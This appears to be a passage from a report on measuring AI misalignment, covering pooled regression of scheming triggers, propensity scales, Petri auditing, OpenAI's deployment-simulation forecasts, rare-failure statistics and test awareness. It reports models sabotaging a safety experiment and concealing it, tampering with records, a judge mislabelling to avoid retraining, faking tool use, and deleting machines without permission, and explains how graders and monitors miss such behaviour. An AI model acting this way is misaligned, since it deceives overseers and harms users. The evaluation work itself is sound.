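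The Bayesian part lets the team combine models that misbehave at very different rates. Each pairing of a model with an environment has its own baseline b, but all the models and environments in a pooled analysis share the same values of c. Models that misbehave 1% and 40% of the time can therefore both contribute to the estimate for, say, goal conflict. The analysis starts from a loose prior guess, centred on a rate of about 5% for each baseline and on zero for each feature's effect, and updates it with the data. The team weighted the data so that every model counted equally and near-copies of one environment did not dominate.

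Pooling data across environments requires assuming that a feature shifts the odds by the same amount in each one. Järviniemi and colleagues say that a more principled model would let each feature's effect vary between environments, but that this would need many more environments than they could build. Huge samples from 11 environments can give precise estimates for those 11 but still predict behaviour in a new environment poorly.

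The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to misbehave, and instructions about acting independently. When stated goals or goal conflicts clearly affected a model in a given environment, they increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect, which the team takes as some evidence against models being strongly driven by consequences. However, the cues about this were often subtle, so some models may have missed them. For most of the models with enough data, the strategic features accounted for 30% to 70% of the regression's explanatory power, and this share did not clearly rise or fall with capability.

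More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from the chip-purchase environment. The Claude 4.5 models almost never held back the email unless there was a goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the manager to confirm before sending, and the scoring counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. Excluding this environment and three other ambiguous ones greatly reduced the effects of goals and goal conflicts in the more capable half of the models. In one of those three, a model had to review transcripts for cheating, and many models "hid" the cheating by failing to read all the files. Although actions are easier to score than motives, testers still have to read transcripts to check which behaviours they are counting.

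The absolute rates depended heavily on the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 532 of 8,307 samples, or 6%, and all 532 came from two of the 11 environments.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they got these rates by revising their environments until some misbehaviour appeared, because the first versions typically produced none. This creates a risk of what they call circular analysis. If a tester keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably lower the rate even if the threat never mattered, because the tester tuned every other detail with the threat present. The team reduced this risk by trying each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. They think this protects their comparisons between features, but not inferences from their environments to ordinary use.

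The team lists other limits. Some models could tell that they were in a test, and Claude Opus 4.5 voiced at least a suspicion of this in about 30% of the transcripts the team scanned. Differences between models are hard to interpret because the models vary in many other ways. The method also records only behaviour, so it cannot show what a model believed or wanted. The team says the study offers no direct evidence about whether models scheme.

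### Measuring a tendency on a scale

The rate at which a model shows a behaviour depends on the tasks in the test, so rates from different tests are hard to compare. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose measuring propensities the way psychologists measure abilities, on a scale that does not depend on the particular questions. Their formula needs a lower and an upper limit for each question, and the practical difficulty is finding them.

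The method starts with a written description of each level of a propensity, from −3 to +3. GPT-4.1 then uses these descriptions to estimate, for each question, the range of levels at which a model would answer correctly. One question offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option is correct because it is worth the most on average ($15), and the estimated range for risk aversion is −3 to 1. A reckless model falls below this range and takes the 1% chance, and a somewhat overcautious model falls above it and takes the $10. After a model has answered about 250 such questions, the method finds the propensity level that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

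The team tried this on risk aversion, introversion, a deliberately trivial preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one does not know about. To check the scale, they used system prompts to push 12 models towards each level in turn. In most cases, the measured level correlated with the intended one at 0.9 or more. Without these prompts, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to reckless.

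The scale slightly improves predictions of success on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first using only the abilities each question demands, then adding its propensity ranges. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a random success above a random failure. On benchmarks the program had not seen, adding propensity ranges raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

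To date a disposition, a developer could measure a model at release, and someone else could measure it again two years later with fresh questions and compare the numbers. That is still some way off for a behaviour like test-rewriting, because the evidence so far comes from multiple-choice questions, and the team leaves agents and long tasks to future work. Both testers would also have to use the same system prompt, since a system prompt easily changed the measurements.

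### Automated auditing

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use other models for much of the work. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays out a scenario over many turns with the model under test. A judge model can then read the transcript and classify what happened.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misbehaviour in models from six developers. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove part of another model's capacity for introspection. The project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In the transcript the paper describes most fully, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a required file with zeros so that the run would change nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when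 the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

After finding such a transcript, the team ran the same scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did, although most of them sometimes interfered openly. In another scenario, a company founder gets an agent to help hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

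The main weakness of automated auditing is that an auditor looking for misbehaviour inflates the rate, partly through luck. Suppose an auditor tries 50 versions of the coding job, runs each 20 times and keeps the version in which the agent cheated most. Even if the true rate were 7% in every version, there would be about a 90% chance that the agent cheated in at least four of the kept version's 20 runs, an apparent rate of at least 20%. Estimating the rate only from new runs of that version would correct the error due to luck.

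They would not correct the other part, which is tailoring. An auditor that keeps adding details, such as a grievance or a reprimand, may find a version that makes the model cheat half the time, even though hardly any customer will ever create those conditions. Lynch and colleagues warn that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models they were working with, and that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version that would provoke it. They developed the sabotage scenario largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's 11 out of 20 does not estimate how often it sabotages research in general. The result does show that Gemini will sabotage research without anyone asking it to, in a situation that the transcripts record in full. An auditor's report is more useful if it also includes how many versions the auditor tried and what the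 model did without the provocation.

A judge model can also distort the rate. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When the prompt said that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse like this, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said this about a "yes" instead, it was wrong in 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the first figure to 6.7%, but in most of the remaining calls the judge gave no valid label. Judges from other developers showed much less of this effect, though the team had picked transcripts on subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Testers can reduce the problem by not telling the judge how its labels will be used, scoring with a program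 where possible, and checking a sample by hand.

### When the numbers look good and the testers are uneasy

All these tests can only detect behaviours that somebody has thought to test for. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

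In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term user feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), described the checks before release. The automated evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers who had talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

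The testers made their remarks before the outcome, so hindsight cannot have influenced them, as it could almost anything written afterwards. The remarks suggest that something about the model had visibly changed before the public saw it. They are also evidence of what OpenAI knew, which may matter more to a regulator than exactly how often the model flattered users.

The testers' remarks are weak evidence of sycophancy in particular. According to the second account, the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. "Slightly off" could describe a model that had become curt just as well as one that had become fawning. If testers feel uneasy about every new model, their unease about this one means little. The public also knows of these remarks only through an account that OpenAI wrote after the withdrawal, and that account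 does not reproduce the testers' notes.

A tester who informally notes that a new checkpoint flatters users can make the note much more valuable, with little effort, by recording the date, the exact checkpoint and the conversation that prompted it. Someone could then run the same prompts many times on that checkpoint and its predecessor, and count how often each one flatters the user. If the new checkpoint does so far more often, there is a measured difference, consistent with the tester's impression, between two sets of weights that existed before release.

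## Predicting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A tester who writes scenarios has to guess which situations will bring out a fault. OpenAI now supplements its other tests with deployment simulation, which replays a large random sample of past user conversations, using an unreleased model to generate new responses. OpenAI uses the results to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports tests of it on OpenAI's own models.

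### The procedure

Suppose that users are talking to model Y, and OpenAI is about to release model X.

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Y, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in software that imitates the real product.
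3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. A grader is a fixed set of instructions for another model, which labels the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label a sample of X's real replies, and the team compares the rates.

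Step 3 addresses a gap in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which was released with a tendency to flatter users because none of the tests OpenAI relied on measured flattery. Real conversations also rarely look like tests to a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

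A company could do the same with the coding agent by restarting last month's customer jobs with the new weights and counting how often the agent rewrites tests. The rate would probably be well below the 7% in the earlier example, because in most jobs an honest repair works and the agent has no reason to change a test. Replay estimates how often users will encounter a fault, which depends on both how often the trigger conditions arise and how the model responds to them. To measure only the agent's response, the company would have to select the jobs in which repairs had failed.

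### What an advance forecast proves

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, lied about tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, by misreporting a tool's output or inventing one. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, having GPT-5.4 write the replies instead, and found a rate of 198 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate in real use after release was 207 per 100,000.

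The replayed conversations were with GPT-5.2, so habits that users formed with GPT-5.4 cannot explain the 198. A flaw in the replay could explain that number, but then the close match with real use would be a coincidence. The team also made the forecast without knowing the outcome, so it could not have adjusted the replay to match.

However, the 198 was "in advance" only in the sense that it came before anyone looked at the results, not before the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report dated 5 March, contains forecasts that OpenAI made before release. The research team publicly registered its own forecasts on 6 March. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. The team's measurements were meant to start a week after deployment and began on 12 March, which puts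 the release on 5 March. The 6 March registration therefore came after release, although the team describes it as pre-release.

The April forecasts are still evidence about the model at release, provided that the team ran them on the released weights. But they can't show what OpenAI had reason to expect on release day. The card can, and at least one of its forecasts pointed the wrong way. It had hateful content falling from 27 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 20 with GPT-5.4. The later measurements show a rise from 18 to 39, which the April forecast correctly anticipated, though it put the new rate at only 25. (The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, since they already disagree about GPT-5.2.)

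### How accurate the forecasts were

One close match could be luck, so the results across many categories matter more. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, and the team reconstructed the others after the fact.

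Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the forbidden kinds of content. The other was to assume that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

They first tested whether each method could predict if a fault would become more or less common, counting only faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. On the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism,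 the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

The forecast rates also correlated with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of a category and a release. The simulation can therefore be used to distinguish common faults from rare ones, but the correlation is weak evidence of calibration, since forecasts that were all three times too high would correlate just as well. The median error, which OpenAI gives as a factor of 1.5, is more informative. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

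For the formal tests, the team scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies turn out to misbehave, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The team registered three hypotheses. The first two were that the simulation would have a better average score than the "same rate as before" guess, and a better one than the challenging prompts. The table gives the p-values, the probability of an average advantage at least that large if the simulation were really no better.

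| Forecasts | Against "same rate as before" | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts with corrected comparison figures, outcomes seen | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes that the team found after seeing the outcomes. One had weakened the challenging-prompts estimates. The other, a copying error, put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "same rate" guess look worse than it was. Both mistakes had made the simulation look better by comparison. Williams and colleagues say that the p-value of 0.0469, though below the usual threshold of 0.05, should not count as confirmation because the corrections came so late.

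The simulation did not beat the "same rate" guess overall, although it scored better in 11 of 20 categories. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, so guessing no change was often accurate. The simulation's average was also hurt by two categories: fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322, and a fault called calculator hacking. Without those two it would have beaten the guess, but almost entirely because of its forecast for lying about tools. The simulation did best where behaviour had changed, which matters most for finding out whether a new model has a new tendency. Its error was smaller than the guess's in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

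The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's replies in ChatGPT. The team audited a sample of about 700,000 conversations after release and found no such behaviour. But this result depends on the assumption that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit can detect calculator hacking.

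### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. This was the simulation's largest miss for that model. The forecast was for a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. Assuming no change would have given a figure only about three times too low.

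To find the source of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers GPT-5.2's prefixes, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it answers its own, and r(5.4) for the real rate after release. Then

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)].

The first bracket compares the same weights on the same kind of conversation in the real product and in the simulation, so it isolates errors caused by an unfaithful simulation. The second keeps the weights and the environment fixed and changes the conversations, so it isolates the effect of changed user traffic. The two can cancel, so the forecast would look perfect if the first were 2 and the second 0.5.

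The environment was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for OpenAI's engineers, who can improve the software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But it also means that a low rate of a behaviour in a replay does not show that the model lacks the disposition. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was far more frequent in the real product than in the simulation, and the forecast alone could not have revealed that gap.

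Investigators can also mistake a change in traffic for a change in the model. In a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates confound this comparison. A rise in complaints after a launch is therefore weak evidence that the new weights behave worse. Running the old and new models on the same conversation prefixes is a better check.

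Williams and colleagues also claim that the method would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. They had GPT-5.1 write new responses to users in earlier conversations, and their automated audit detected the behaviour. A replay can reveal a fault that is missing from the original conversations because it reuses only the situation, such as a user asking a question that involves a sum, and the new model writes the response.

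This is good evidence that GPT-5.1's weights had the tendency before any customer used them. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have noticed it, because the team already knew about the fault when it ran this check. The fault was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" about what the audit can detect.

### Replaying an agent's work

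A tester can replay a chat from its text, but an agent's next step may depend on files, servers and websites that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead have a second model simulate the tools' responses. They give it the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only network access. The second model can run many commands on the copied code and return the real output.

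They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge saw the real ending of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other for eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In a later test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

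OpenAI used the simulator to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on its employees' coding work. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use, it found increases of a similar size, though the absolute rates stayed low. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

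Both results concern internal use, and OpenAI warns against reading them as direct measures of safety for outside customers. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the replay was not purely a forecast from the old model's traffic. Its advantage over monitoring was that both models faced the same jobs. A company could test the coding agent in the same way, without giving the new version access to any customer's project.

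### Replays by outsiders

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its users got free access to the models in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in real use.

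The forecasts were less accurate but still useful, and their correlation with real rates was 0.65. In the main study, which used three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations all took place more than a year before GPT-5.1 came out. None could have come from GPT-5.1's users, so this test usefully complements OpenAI's replay of more recent traffic.

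Replaying old chats is a poor way to predict faults involving tools and longer tasks. For the six such categories, which include calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without seeing the model's reasoning.

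Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke serious misbehaviour, so both methods may mostly be measuring ordinary faults such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

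An outsider can run these tests before release only if the developer grants early access. Otherwise, the outsider has to test the released model and argue that it had the same disposition before release because its weights have not changed.

### Filters, single replies and graders

The forecasts in the main study cover only part of ChatGPT's use, because Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who discuss private matters may be especially likely to opt out, so the sample could miss faults that appear in those conversations. The sample also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

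The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the new model tends to lead users gradually into an argument or a delusion, one reply may not reveal it. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were of average rates, which rare conversations that slowly deteriorate would barely affect.

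Graders also make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives figures for the monitor that the company uses on coding agents. Over repeated runs, the monitor gave a rating of serious 97.6% of the time on 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as serious misbehaviour, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline ones. The check after release does not expose errors of this kind, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all lies about tools before release and half of them afterwards, the two will still agree, so a good match does not show how common the behaviour really is.

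Finally, OpenAI is checking its own forecasts. It holds the conversations, runs the models, writes the graders and measures the outcomes, and there is only the team's word that nobody looked at the results before 21 April. Public registration limits how far the team could have adjusted its forecasts later, and publishing mistakes that had worked in its favour is a good sign. But the follow-up has been inconsistent. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that some estimates were significantly biased. By the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. To avoid this, a developer could archive the graders and simulation software along with the weights, so that someone can still run the original check after the software changes.

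## What a clean test record proves

Suppose the developer gives the coding agent 1,000 different bug-fixing jobs before release, and the agent never rewrites a test. This rules out a high rate of test-rewriting on jobs like those, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks the tendency. The agent might still rewrite tests once in every 2,000 jobs, or only on a kind of job that nobody tried, or only when nothing about the job suggests an evaluation.

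### The arithmetic of zero

If the agent rewrites a test with probability p in each job, and the jobs are independent of one another, the chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

For 1,000 clean jobs, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a record this clean would be less than 5%. But if customers run the agent a million times a day on similar jobs, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 rewritten tests a day. The real number may well be zero, but the record is compatible with anything up to about 3,000. To lower the bound to one case a day, the developer would need three million clean jobs.

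Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that never appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety methods, calls the 3/n bound the rule of three. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it for estimating the risk of side effects that the trials did not find. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

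For a model, the thoroughness of testing depends mostly on the quality of the grader. If the grader notices only a fraction s of the cases, the clean record limits s × p, so the bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n). A grader that catches half of all rewritten tests doubles the bound to 0.6%, or 6,000 cases a day. The developer can estimate s by giving the grader transcripts that contain known examples of the behaviour. If nobody has realistic examples, both s and the bound are guesses.

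### Repeated runs and untested conditions

The 0.3% bound came from 1,000 different bugs. If the developer ran one bug 1,000 times, the bound would apply only to that bug.

Most test suites fall somewhere in between, with several runs of each of many jobs. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives as

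DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the average number of runs per job, and ρ measures how much more alike two runs of the same job are than two runs of different jobs. Dividing the total number of runs by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent runs. Suppose the developer tests the model on 50 bugs, 20 times each. If ρ is 0.5, DEFF is 10.5, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 50, and the bound is about 6%.

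The correction can be large. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) compared the two calculations on popular tests and found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so tripling it means the sample is worth about a ninth of its apparent size. Software such as *evalci* (2026) makes this correction by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers. But this doesn't work for a clean record, because resampling zeros only produces more zeros. Nobody can estimate ρ from such a record either, because nothing in it varies. The cautious approach is to count each job once, however many times it was repeated.

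Even a clean record on 1,000 different bugs limits the rate only for the kind of job the developer sampled. If 50 of the jobs had a deadline, the bound for jobs with deadlines is 6%. If none did, the tests set no bound for those jobs, and more tests without deadlines won't set one either.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how likely the behaviour was in each test. An agent may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of cheating on one bug and a 1 in a billion chance on another, but a single run on each will almost certainly look clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure the probability that each prompt produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

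The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert it back into a probability.

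Step 3 relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The upper tails of many different distributions take one of a few standard shapes, and if that shape is the Gumbel, the line in step 3 is approximately straight. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel tail, but their main evidence is that the forecasts often work.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 bugs gives the agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of cheating (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the worst of 10,000 bugs will give a chance of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 will give about 2%.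 The developer could therefore forecast noticeable cheating from a test in which the agent may never have cheated.

Users may also encounter failures even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If failures are independent and pᵢ is the chance of failure on prompt i, the chance of at least one failure across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). An agent that does 100,000 jobs, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of cheating on each, has about a 63% chance of cheating at least once.

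Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The tail method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more here because they give the developer false reassurance.

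Another experiment is closer to the coding agent's case. The team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The tail method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, it was modestly better than the simpler method, with an average error of 14 points compared with 18. It was much better at forecasting what fraction of system prompts would lead to a bad choice, where it was typically off by a factor of about 11 and the simpler method by a factor of more than 10,000.

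The forecasts assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when users change their requests after seeing how the model responds, or when customers find a new use for the product. The line also depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky test set can tilt it badly, and a small set may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. No forecast went more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. After a 1,000-prompt test, a product with a million uses a day would reach that limit on its first day.

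Rare behaviour is also harder to measure in agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular sentence directly from the model's token probabilities. That doesn't work for an agent, which can rewrite a test in countless ways over hundreds of steps. The developer would have to run each job many times, and measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance takes tens of thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the number of runs by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the worst.

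Replaying real conversations makes the test prompts more representative, but it can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. (The chance is about 10%.) They propose including more of the conversations that seem risky and then correcting the estimate for the biased sample. This would help only if testers could guess which conversations are risky.

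### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in real use, but a model that can tell the two apart might not. Williams and colleagues measured in three ways how well GPT-5.2 can tell them apart. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with two groups of conventional alignment tests, one designed to provoke scheming and the other cheating on tasks.

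| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model's chain of thought says that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Its chain of thought discusses how someone will monitor or score it | 61.87–76.03% | 0.12% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the finished transcript and asked, calls it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |

The last row shows that almost every test was easy to recognise, mostly by its format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name. Ordinary tests of coding and mathematics were just as recognisable. GPT-5.2 mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

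The difference between the first and last rows shows why a model's silence about being tested doesn't prove that it failed to notice. Even in the group where GPT-5.2 mentioned testing most often, it didn't do so in about 73% of samples. But another copy of the model could identify nearly all of those samples as tests when asked. This shows that the clues were there and that the model could use them, which it can do without mentioning them. It doesn't prove that the first copy noticed.

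A monitor can miss a model's awareness of being tested, because it can find that awareness only in text it can read, and outside testers often can't read the full chain of thought. A model's behaviour may also depend on features that happen to be common in tests, such as tidy files or short conversations, even if the model never represents the situation as a test, and no search of its reasoning would reveal that dependence.

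Models often say they might be in a test and then do the job as they otherwise would, so such a remark doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. Testers can get some evidence of whether it did by running the same job with and without the details that suggest a test and comparing what the model does.

Awareness of being tested can also make bad results hard to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which models took unsanctioned actions during cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They point out that when a model correctly states that its environment is simulated and then misbehaves, it is harder to tell whether it would do the same in deployment. The transcript still proves that the weights will produce the behaviour in a simulated environment, but it is weaker evidence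 of what the model would do to a real customer.

### The UK AISI case study

UK AISI has tried to build tests that models cannot recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for a tendency to sabotage AI safety research in OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had to monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself. Some tasks aimed to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities. The assistant could sabotage such work by, for example, writing poor training data.

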